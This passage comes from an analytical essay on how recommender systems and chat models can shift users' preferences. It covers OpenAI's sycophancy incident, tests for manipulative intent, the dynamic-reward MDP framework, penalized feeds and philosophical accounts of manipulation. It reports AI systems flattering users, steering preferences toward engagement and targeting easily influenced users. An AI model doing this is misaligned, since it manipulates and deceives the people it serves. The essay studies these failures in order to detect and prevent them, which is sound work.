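The company explained the failure in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Its evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt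 the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

This is good evidence that user feedback can push a widely used model towards pleasing people, but weak evidence about intent. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report retraining the model without the ratings. It also did not report whether the model treated easily influenced users differently, as the model in the simulated therapy task did. A model that generally agrees with users would earn approval from people who already like agreement, without planning or changing what they want. OpenAI described the model's replies but did not report measurements of users' preferences before and after.

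### What would show intent in Bob's case

The most informative test of Bob's platform would be to retrain it on people like Bob whom the videos cannot convert. The earlier versions of his case would then give different results:

| Why the conspiracy playlist pays | Choice when it can convert Bob | Choice after retraining, when it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Converting him brings clicks | conspiracy | gardening (5 clicks against 3) |
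| Lurid thumbnails bring clicks | conspiracy | conspiracy (6 clicks against 5) |
| An advertiser pays a higher fee | conspiracy | conspiracy |

The choice depends on the conversion only in the first row. The evidence would be stronger if the platform also found new ways to convert Bob. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest looking for adaptation that maintains or increases a system's influence on a person. If Bob became immune to videos but not to podcasts, and the retrained platform switched to conspiracy podcasts even though they got fewer clicks at first, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

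A result of "no change" would not rule out intent, because the test detects a reason only if removing it changes the choice. With lurid thumbnails, the platform might gain from both the thumbnails and the conversion, and either gain could be enough to justify the playlist. Researchers also disagree about whose intent a positive result would show. Kenton and colleagues attribute the goal-directedness to the policy together with the process that trained it. Someone who thinks intent requires the deployed feed to plan would also want evidence from the feed's internal workings.

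The tests also differ in the access they need. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires knowing the system's utilities and probabilities, and Ashton's requires knowing what the system foresees, so applying either one directly means examining the system's internals or making strong assumptions about them. The retraining test doesn't require access to internals, but it requires the company's training software and a population that recommendations cannot change. Recommendations can change real people, so the company would have to use simulated users or break the link between a recommendation and its later reward. Krueger and colleagues tried the second approach by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in their simplest tests but not on the simulated news site.

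Outsiders can run prompt tests on a chat model, though these have the weaknesses that the C-4 example showed. For a feed, they could look for the pattern from the political simulation. Suppose two groups of users have similar click histories, but one is easier to convert. If the feed shows unpopular conspiracy videos only to that group, and stops showing that group unpopular videos once its members convert, it is probably choosing the videos for their effect on users. Occasional unpopular videos shown equally to both groups would look more like ordinary trial and error.

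## What would the user have wanted without the system?

The counterfactual-preference account compares what people want after using a system with what they would have wanted without its steering. A large gap counts against the system, regardless of its reward or why it steered them. In Bob's case, the relevant question is whether he would have come to believe the conspiracy theories even if the platform hadn't steered him toward the videos.

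### Influence as a departure from inaction

Carroll, Foote and colleagues make this comparison precise with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process models a system that acts step by step, specifying the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each result, and a single reward function that scores every step. A DR-MDP adds a person whose cognitive state $\theta$ can change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can affect $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Bob's example is a DR-MDP with two actions and two cognitive states.

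Over $H$ steps, a person passes through a sequence of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume that the system could follow an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. The probabilities of the different sequences under inaction make up the person's natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

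$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

If the system does nothing for three steps, Bob's sequence is certain to be original, original, original. If it shows him a conspiracy video at each step, the sequence is original, believer, believer. The system therefore influences Bob, and we can establish this without looking at its reward.

Timing matters because the definition compares whole sequences. A feed that converts Bob in March influences him even if his brother would have converted him in June. But the definition compares only probabilities, so it can overlook changes to individuals. Suppose one in ten people like Bob would become believers without the feed. If the feed stops those people from converting and converts a different tenth at the same moment, the probabilities stay the same. The feed has then influenced nobody under the definition,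 though a fifth of these people have different views than they would have had without it.

In this account, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Like Carey's impact incentive, this definition covers side effects, such as Bob's conversion when the platform is only trying to earn the advertiser's fee. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that even an objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly creates an incentive for influence if random actions happen to change people.

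Almost anything counts as influence under this definition. A shift in one user out of a million makes the two sides unequal, and a cognitive state can include moods and beliefs, so a sad film influences its audience. Identifying the shifts that deserve concern requires measuring their size and deciding which departures from the baseline are acceptable.

### Estimating preferences nobody can see

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to supply both. They describe a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, with one number for each feature of the content, such as its topic. Each item $x$ has a matching list of how much of each feature it contains. The item's value to the user is $x^T u_t$, which is the sum of the products of the matching entries.

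A platform can't observe $u_t$. It sees only the slates it offered, meaning the lists of items on screen, and what the user picked from each one. To get from picks to preferences, the method assumes a choice model:

$$\mathbb{P}(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto \mathbb{P}(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^T u_t}$$

The first factor is the share of slate $s_t$ that consists of items like $x$. The second is larger for items the user values more, and a larger $\beta$ makes the user choose those items more consistently. Suppose half the slate is gardening, which Bob values at 2, and half is conspiracy, which he values at 1. With $\beta = 1$, he picks gardening about 73% of the time.

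The method needs this assumption because clicks alone don't fully determine users' preferences. If the choice model is wrong, its predictions of users' choices tend to get worse, which a platform can check. But two different sets of preferences can predict exactly the same choices, and then the platform can't tell them apart, however much click data it has.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a neural network to estimate how preferences change, rather than assuming they already know. The network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model uses that distribution to predict the user's next pick, and training reduces the prediction error. To predict picks well over many steps, the network has to learn how preferences change.

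An engineer can then test a feed before anyone uses it. The network simulates which of the items the new feed would show a user picks, adds that pick to the user's history, and repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences. Bob's sister has a harder problem, because the old feed has already changed Bob. One network can use his later choices to estimate what he wanted at the start, and another can simulate how he would have developed from there under a different feed.

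### Safe shifts and the distance D

Nobody has a complete list of the good ways for preferences to change, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues name a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful. They propose that designers investigate any feed whose effects differ greatly from these shifts. Because the list leaves out some good changes, the method will flag some harmless feeds.

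The first safe shift is no change at all, so the user keeps their initial preferences. The paper calls this very crude. The second is the natural preference shift. Ideally, this is how preferences would change in someone who could take in all the available content and fully control how their own tastes developed. No such person exists, so the paper approximates this shift with a random feed, which at least removes the recommender's power to choose.

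They measure the gap between a feed's effect and a safe shift as

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^T u_t^{\pi} - x_t^T u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the feed being tested, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what the user wants under that feed, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have wanted under the safe shift. In other words, $D$ takes the things Bob now watches and asks how much more he likes them than the Bob of the baseline would have.

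An invented example with three topics shows what this measure picks up. Under a random feed, Bob would have come to value gardening at 4, conspiracy at 1 and music at 5. Three other feeds each leave him with different preferences, and he then picks one video:

| Feed | Gardening | Conspiracy | Music | Bob picks | $D$ for that pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (baseline) | 4 | 1 | 5 | | |
| Feed A | 4 | 6 | 5 | conspiracy | 6 − 1 = 5 |
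| Feed B | 1 | 1 | 5 | gardening | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Feed C | 4 | 1 | 0 | gardening | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Feed A has made Bob keen on conspiracy videos, and $D$ is large, as it should be. Feed B has shown him so many dull gardening videos that it has put him off his hobby. He still picks one because the slate contains little else, and $D$ is negative. Unlike an ordinary distance, $D$ is signed, so a feed that spoils something Bob enjoyed scores better than one that leaves him exactly on the baseline. Positive and negative values can also cancel over several steps. Feed C has destroyed his love of music by never playing him any. Because he didn't pick music, the sum excludes the music entries and $D$ is zero.

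An ordinary geometric distance between the two lists of preferences would give 5, 3 and 5. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs, but $D$ is convenient for training. If a designer subtracts a multiple of $D$ from engagement for each of the two safe shifts, the objective becomes, after rescaling, a weighted sum of three terms. These measure the value of the same picks under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under a random feed. A feed then scores well by offering things the user would like under all three sets of preferences.

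### The 2022 simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Preferences and items were both directions on a circle, and users got the most value from items that pointed the same way as their preferences. Users started near 130° and gradually adopted preferences that seemed convenient given what they expected the feed to keep offering. Users near 80° chose more predictably than most, and users near 270° chose even more predictably, which gave a feed an incentive to move users toward those angles.

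The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories, each a record of ten successive slates and choices. They trained the user model on 7,500 of these and checked it on the rest. Separately, they trained some feeds by reinforcement learning over many steps, and other "myopic" feeds that considered only the next choice. The table gives results for feeds trained directly on the simulated users, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. "Penalized" feeds used the three-part objective with equal weights.

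| Picks valued by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalized myopic | Penalized reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined metric | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty got the most engagement by pushing users towards 270°, nearly opposite the 80° that a random feed tended to push them towards. Those users liked what they picked, but on balance they would have disliked it under either their initial preferences or the preferences a random feed would have given them. Measured against the random feed, $D$ is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58 without the penalty and 0.71 with it. The myopic feed pushed users in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but not as far,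 so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

The last column also shows that the odd sign of $D$ can occur outside an invented example. Measured against initial preferences, the penalized feed has a $D$ of 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. Its users' preferences had shifted away from what they were picking.

The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized feed was trained to maximize the combined metric. It does show that a feed can learn to satisfy all three versions of a user at once, at least in this setting. Whether the users were better off depends on whether those are the right versions to judge by. Engagement also fell by about 30%. The paper calls this drop slight, but a company would probably not consider it slight.

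In practice a platform would have only the learned user model, so the researchers also trained feeds on that model's simulated choices and then tested them on the "true" users. The results held up well. The penalized feed scored lower than the unpenalized one on engagement (5.48 versus 6.40) but higher on the combined metric (15.52 versus 3.36).

The learned model was less reliable for measurement. It ranked the feeds correctly, but it gave the original unpenalized feed a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It also estimated $D$ against the random feed at 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. An auditor relying on it would have known which feed was worse but badly underestimated how far that feed had moved people.

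No real users took part, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues list several ways in which reality would be harder. They built the environment so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which might take far more data to capture. The training data also made estimation easier, because half of it came from a feed that behaved randomly 80% of the time and so resembled the baseline the model later had to estimate. On a platform that has never run anything like a random feed, the model would have to extrapolate much further.

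### The baseline problem

Everything so far depends on what "without the system" means. Take Ellen, who is twelve and uses an app that chooses her maths exercises. In September she rates maths 4 out of 10, and in June she rates it 6. Suppose we somehow knew how she would have felt in June under each alternative:

| Baseline | Ellen's rating in June | Shift attributed to the app |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 4 | +2 |
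| Random exercises | 3 | +3 |
| No app | 6 | 0 |
| A human tutor | 8 | −2 |

Ellen's liking for maths rose from 4 to 6, but the app's effect depends on what it is compared with. Random exercises would often have been too hard and put her off, so compared with those, the app made her like maths more. With no app, she would have joined a friend's maths club and come to like the subject just as much, so by that comparison the app had no effect. A good tutor would have inspired her to like it even more, so compared with a tutor, the app held her back.

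One advantage of using initial preferences as the baseline is that a company can try to measure them before it does anything. But this baseline makes the normal changes of growing up look suspect. A feed designed to preserve initial preferences would try to keep a twelve-year-old's tastes fixed, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they don't want a system that does that.

A random feed allows people to change, but it also influences them in ways that depend on the platform's library. If a third of the videos promote conspiracies, a third of a random feed will too, and Bob's "natural" development will include watching many of them. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a chat model, since a random string of words isn't a conversation.

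The DR-MDP definitions use the absence of the system as their baseline, which is intuitive but can be hard to specify. A platform has to put something at the top of the screen, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues admit that their choice of a default in one example is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study real platforms often use a chronological feed. If the baseline removes the platform altogether, researchers have to work out what people would do instead, and many would open another app. Suppose two feeds show Bob the same videos, and either one alone would have converted him at the same moment. If only one is removed, he still converts, so by this test neither influenced him. It makes more sense to compare against a world without both feeds, but a company that audits only its own product would not do so.

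A designer can also skip the alternative policy and assume how tastes would drift. Farquhar and colleagues tried this alongside a random baseline in their simulated feed, assuming that each user's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more attractive at every step. That may be realistic, but if the baseline assumes that obsessions deepen, a feed that deepens someone's obsession will look close to natural.

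The human tutor is a different sort of baseline because parents hire tutors to influence their child. Comparing the app with a tutor means comparing it with influence that people already accept. This doesn't isolate what the app caused, and isn't meant to.

A baseline can help measure what a system caused, or it can set a standard for what a system may do. To measure an effect, researchers can use almost any baseline, such as a random feed, as long as they state it clearly. To call that effect manipulation, they must also argue that the baseline is the right standard, which data about Ellen cannot establish.

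### Setting a budget for influence

Any system that people use a lot will probably change them somewhat, so one response is to limit the change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include such a limit, "bounded influence", among several constraints on systems that shape what people want. They leave the baseline policy $\pi_0$ open and suggest that it should vary with context. The baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

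At each time $t$ they measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

The system must keep the sum of these distances within a budget, $B$, and each distance within a cap, $\delta_{\max}$. If $d$ is an ordinary distance, these limits catch both feeds that $D$ missed, the one that spoiled gardening and the one that destroyed Bob's interest in music.

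Because $\Delta_\theta$ compares averages, it can miss polarization. If a feed is just as likely to push someone far to the left as equally far to the right, their expected position doesn't change and $\Delta_\theta$ is zero. The DR-MDP definition would detect this because it compares whole distributions.

The cap also limits the total gap at time $t$, $\Delta_\theta(t)$, whereas Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change. A feed may therefore jump straight to the cap at the first opportunity. Limiting speed would require a bound on how much preferences move from one step to the next.

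A lasting shift also counts against the budget at every step. If the budget is 10 and the cap is 2, a feed that moves Bob by 1 at the first of ten steps and leaves him there uses the whole budget. A feed that leaves him alone until the tenth step and then moves him by 2 uses only 2, though he ends up further from where he would have been. An auditor who checked each ten-step period separately could miss a conversion that happened at the end of one.

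Kanwal and Tran do not propose values for $B$ or $\delta_{\max}$, and describe these as open questions. The values would be hard to set even with excellent data. A budget large enough for a year of Ellen's maths lessons might also be large enough for Bob's conversion, and the constraint does not depend on which direction a person moved.

### When natural change is worse

The account seems to assume that people develop well if left alone, but often they don't. Someone may be developing a gambling addiction without any app's influence. The test would fail an app that steers him towards football, because it moves him far from his baseline, but pass one that keeps him gambling as he would have anyway. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when a person's path already contains harm, and they give addiction as an example.

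Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a gentler case that is harder for the theory to handle. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and unwilling. The possible states, the actions and the way each action changes her have exactly the same structure as in Bob's example. A definition that uses only this structure must classify the trainer the same way as the conspiracy feed, though many people would want to treat them differently.

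People may also have never had the chance to form some preferences. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), an economics paper, argues that people often need experience to find out what they value, and that what they learn depends on which things they experience together. Someone who has only heard jazz at dull receptions can't easily tell whether they dislike the jazz or the receptions. Left alone, they may avoid jazz for life. A playlist that introduced them to jazz at home would depart from their natural preferences, but it would also help them find out whether they like it. The paper also points out that platforms can arrange experience to slow this learning, so the argument doesn't excuse feeds in general.

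Defenders can answer that a safe shift doesn't have to be the best possible one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues treat a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate, and designers can add to the list when they find changes they trust. That is a fair reply to the cases of Diana and the jazz playlist, where a human reviewer could dismiss the false alarms. It doesn't help the gambler, because an app that keeps him on his existing path never sets off an alarm. Designers who add shifts because they think them good for people are also judging which preferences are better, which the baseline was supposed to let them avoid.

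### The verdict on Bob

On this account, the platform clearly influenced Bob in the original example, because doing nothing would have left him as he was. This holds whether the platform acted for clicks, for an advertiser's fee or through a random error. His first conspiracy video adds nothing to $D$, because he still has his original preferences and rates it at −100 either way. Every later one adds 100 − (−100) = 200. A feed trained on the three-part objective with equal weights would not show him these videos, since the first would score −300 and each later one would score 100 − 100 − 100 = −100.

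The answer is less comfortable if Bob is already a believer when he joins. In the example, he would stop believing at the next step if the platform did nothing. If it keeps showing him conspiracy videos, his preferences stay as they were when he joined, but the shift relative to inaction is as large as before. The three-part objective now favours the videos, because his current and initial preferences both rate each one at +100, which outweighs the −100 from the preferences he would otherwise have had.

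## Which of a person's changing preferences should judge the change?

A baseline can show how far Bob's preferences as a believer are from the ones he would otherwise have had, but not which of the two should judge the videos. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this problem normative ambiguity. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward expected under policy $\pi$, as valued in cognitive state $\theta$, then no $\pi$ satisfies

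$$V_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that some policy could bring about.

Bob has two such states. Over ten steps, showing him a conspiracy video every time scores −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his preferences as a believer, while doing nothing scores 0 by both. The two sets of preferences therefore have different best policies. There would be no ambiguity if they differed only in the scores they assigned and agreed on the best policy. For example, if the believer merely disliked the videos less, rating each at −10, doing nothing would still be best by both sets of preferences.

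A single reward function that treats Bob's opinions as one more fact about the world doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which of his valuations it uses when his opinions change halfway through. The obvious choice is his valuation at the time.

### When converting Bob starts to pay

Carroll, Foote and colleagues call the resulting total real-time reward. The first video costs 100, and each of the remaining $H-1$ videos earns 100. Always influencing him therefore scores $-100 + 100(H-1)$:

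| Number of steps, $H$ | Always show conspiracy videos | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

The policies tie over two steps, and influence scores higher over three or more. The exact value of doing nothing makes little difference. If the original Bob valued each step of inaction at 10, inaction would win 20 to 0 over two steps, but influence would still win 100 to 30 over three.

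Someone who cares only about how people feel at each moment might accept this result, since ten steps contain one bad experience and nine good ones. But adding the scores makes sense only if Bob's −100 and his +100 are on the same scale. The original Bob could protect himself by multiplying his dislike of conversion by the number of steps to come. The converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

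They also note that real-time reward can pick the wrong policy even when every version of a person agrees on the right one. Suppose a user has two moods and prefers gardening videos to conspiracy videos in both. In his usual mood, he rates gardening 2 and conspiracy 1. Conspiracy videos put him in an excitable mood, in which he rates gardening 52 and conspiracy 51. Over ten steps, gardening earns 20 and conspiracy earns 460 (1 for the first step and 51 for each of the other nine). Maximising real-time reward therefore selects conspiracy videos, because they put him in a mood in which he gives higher ratings.

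Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general result about long horizons for cases with two reward functions, predictable effects and a change that nobody can undo. In these cases, real-time reward makes influence optimal over a long enough horizon if the system could earn a higher average reward per step after the change, scored by the new preferences, than the best average it could earn without changing the person, scored by the old ones. This is because the system loses reward once, when it makes the change, but gains reward at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he reverts when the videos stop, but the same reasoning applies to him. It also covers a child who hates the first month of violin lessons and loves the next ten years, so it doesn't establish whether the influence is bad.

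Krueger and colleagues had argued for keeping systems short-sighted, and a horizon of one or two steps would protect Bob. But a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait if it attracts more clicks than honest news, even though clickbait leaves readers disillusioned and less satisfied later. A system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account and shows news at every step except the last, when there is no later loss to consider. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

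### Eight possible judges

A different objective might solve the problem if a different horizon cannot. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the value that cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ is again the expected total under policy $\pi$. In every row except the last, the system maximizes the expected value of the formula.

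| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob from three steps |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Converts Bob even with one step |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Changing the person should not change the score | Lock-in; can make the later person miserable |
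| Natural shifts | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | The judge should develop as the person would have without the system | Gives up on improving natural development; can still cause bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, subject to $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Rule out influence, then serve the person as they are | Rules out good influence; often leaves only inaction |
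| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change it | Clickbait; less capable systems |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One set of preferences, $\theta^*$, is the right one | Someone has to choose it |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguously desirable (ParetoUD) | $V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for all $\theta$, with no allowed policy better for one $\theta$ and at least as good for the rest | No version of the person should lose from the system's existence | Often allows only inaction |

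Final reward gives a system the most freedom to manipulate, because only the preferences the person ends up with count. With a single step, converting Bob scores +100 instead of −100. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think this objective is close to the standard way of training chat models, in which raters compare replies after reading them. In their example, a user named Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained for her eventual satisfaction, it might be easier for it to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat fast food without guilt and be truly satisfied.

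Initial reward can still give the system an incentive to influence Bob, even though his later opinions do not count. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps him one. If he somehow recovered the views he held before he became a believer, the system would convert him back, even though he would then object. Retraining it on his latest preferences might not help, because a believer will ask to stay a believer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, if a patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought on the first day, a therapy chatbot could encourage those patterns when he is about to question them.

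Maximizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it uses to evaluate the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy. He never starts, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did start, he would come to hate the life. Under initial reward, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then rate every further step at −10. The natural-shifts objective leads to the same policy, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Under final reward, the best policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, so that his ambition returns and the final evaluation uses his original preferences.

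ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It rejects a policy if any version of the person would rather the system had done nothing, so the original Bob can veto every conspiracy video. Kanwal and Tran object that it would probably recommend inaction in many real settings. It can also be too permissive. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and therefore drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. His new anxiety doesn't count against the policy, since the anxious Charlie is equally anxious whichever policy he is judging. Yet Charlie's rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5.

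### Why Bob and Diana get the same answer

Diana and her AI trainer have the same formal structure as Bob and his feed, so every objective in the list treats the two cases alike. Given enough steps, real-time and final reward get Diana to exercise but also make Bob a believer. Natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD protect Bob but leave Diana inactive, as do initial and myopic reward if both people start out uninfluenced. The privileged objective can influence Diana without influencing Bob, but only if someone chooses her later preferences and his earlier ones by hand as the standard.

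The same table could describe education, with the same numbers, if difficult novels replaced the conspiracy videos and a keen reader replaced the believer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right behaviour, it may be impossible to identify from a DR-MDP's formal structure alone.

A critic can reply that the model leaves out what matters, such as the fact that Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs and Diana's do not. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. Their argument is strongest against attempts to detect manipulation only from people's preferences before and after the change. It doesn't rule out a formal definition that also depends on how the change came about.

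One could also ask people which preferences they would like to have. The original Bob could say he doesn't want to become someone who loves conspiracy videos. But Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that these second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones. The believer is likely to be glad that he is a believer, so he and the original Bob would also disagree about which preferences to have.

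### How philosophers weigh earlier and later selves

Philosophers have studied this disagreement mostly in choices people make about their own lives. One answer is that a preference stops counting once the person no longer has it. Parfit finds it implausible that we should try to fulfil desires we no longer have and will never have again. On this view, a woman who spent years wanting to be a musician but now cares only about physics need not join a band because she once wanted to.

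On this view, Bob's original wish counts against showing him the first video, because he still has that wish. It doesn't count against the hundredth if he has lost the wish by then and will never have it again. To apply this view, a company would need to measure whether users whose preferences have changed eventually return to their old ones, which takes follow-up long after the influence ends. The drawback is that the more thoroughly a feed changes someone's preferences, the less their old preferences count against it.

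This argument may not apply to Bob's original preference, because he wanted the platform to withhold the videos even if he became a believer. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a talk from the University of Oxford, distinguishes such unconditional desires from conditional ones, which a person wants fulfilled only if they still have them. Some philosophers think fulfilling an unconditional desire is still good for a person who has lost it, though the talk argues against this. Researchers could at least separate the two kinds in a survey by asking, "Would you still want this if you changed your mind?"

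People's judgements also depend on whether an experience is in the past or the future. Parfit imagines a patient who wakes in hospital unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over, even though counting every hour equally favours the single hour. Someone's verdict on months of influence may likewise depend on how much of it lies ahead, so researchers need to report when they asked.

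Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a collection of selves at different times and asks how the present self should choose for all of them. His answer is to use a weighted average of what each self values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, turns this into a test that a nudge passes only if it comes out ahead by the person's weighted average both before and after the nudge.

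The average matters because simple approval can mislead. Suppose a government nudges a man to adopt a child, and he gives these values to the two lives:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

He prefers parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, so he would approve of the nudge whenever anyone asked. But he values his life far less once he is a parent. His present self scores parenthood at 128, and his later self scores it at 12. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Remaining child-free would leave his values unchanged and score 120, so the nudge fails.

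The test's result for Bob depends heavily on how he is divided into selves. With three-quarters of the weight on the original Bob, conversion scores −75 + 25 = −50, against 0 for inaction, and the platform fails. But if each of ten steps counts as a separate self with equal weight, there are nine believers and one original Bob, and conversion scores +80. Pettigrew notes that a self might instead last from one change of preferences to the next, which would leave two Bobs again. He also allows people to ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and the original Bob may see believers that way.

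A researcher using this test would need Bob's valuations before and after the change, on a common scale, and the weights he gives his other selves. Pettigrew suggests inferring the weights from what people say and from their past choices, but admits that many people have never settled on any. In that case, he thinks a government may nudge someone only towards ends they would have chosen on reflection. He objects to going further because it would let a very powerful actor shape what people want. A large platform could be such an actor.

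L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience casts doubt on the valuations themselves. In a distinction quoted in Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises their core preferences or their sense of being themselves. Someone who has an experience of both kinds does not know beforehand what they are judging, and afterwards judges it by new standards. Paul and Sunstein's *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) concludes that there may be no single answer to whether people are better off by their own judgment, because they might be happy either way.

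User surveys therefore need to ask both people whom a feed has changed and a comparison group whom it hasn't. Even if 90% of the first group say they are glad of the change, the second might be just as glad to have stayed as they were. In that case, their approval can't decide between the two outcomes. Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare might, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives are comparable.

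Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, judges a change in values by how it happened instead of choosing between the earlier and the later person. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, so lock-in can be wrong even though the person's preferences never change. Ammann's provisional test is how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who goes to concerts because he suspects he is missing something in jazz meets this test, but someone whom a cult drugs and pressures into loving jazz does not, even though both end up with the same taste.

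A researcher would then measure the process as well as the preferences. Platform records could show whether Bob searched for the first conspiracy video or the feed recommended it. An experiment could have users mark such videos as unwanted and count how many the feed still shows them. If nobody forced the feed on Bob but he never steered it either, his case would fall somewhere between those of the concert-goer and the cult.

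## When does influence violate a person's autonomy?

Like Ammann, many philosophers of manipulation judge influence by how it works rather than by the preferences it produces. Most of them connect the wrong of manipulation with autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life, but they disagree about which kinds of influence interfere with it.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence counts as covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. For example, a feed might detect that Bob is lonely and show him videos that welcome him into a small circle of people who know the truth. If he knew what the feed was doing, he could discount the videos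 or leave.

Nobody can know everything that influences them, so this account needs a standard for how much a person has to know. Its defenders suggest that people should be able to rely on ordinary assumptions about what they are looking at. Smokers don't need to understand the psychology of disgust to see why a cigarette packet shows a diseased lung, and Bob doesn't need to understand the ranking formula behind his feed. But the feed is covert if he assumes that it picks videos that suit his current tastes when it actually picks videos that will change them.

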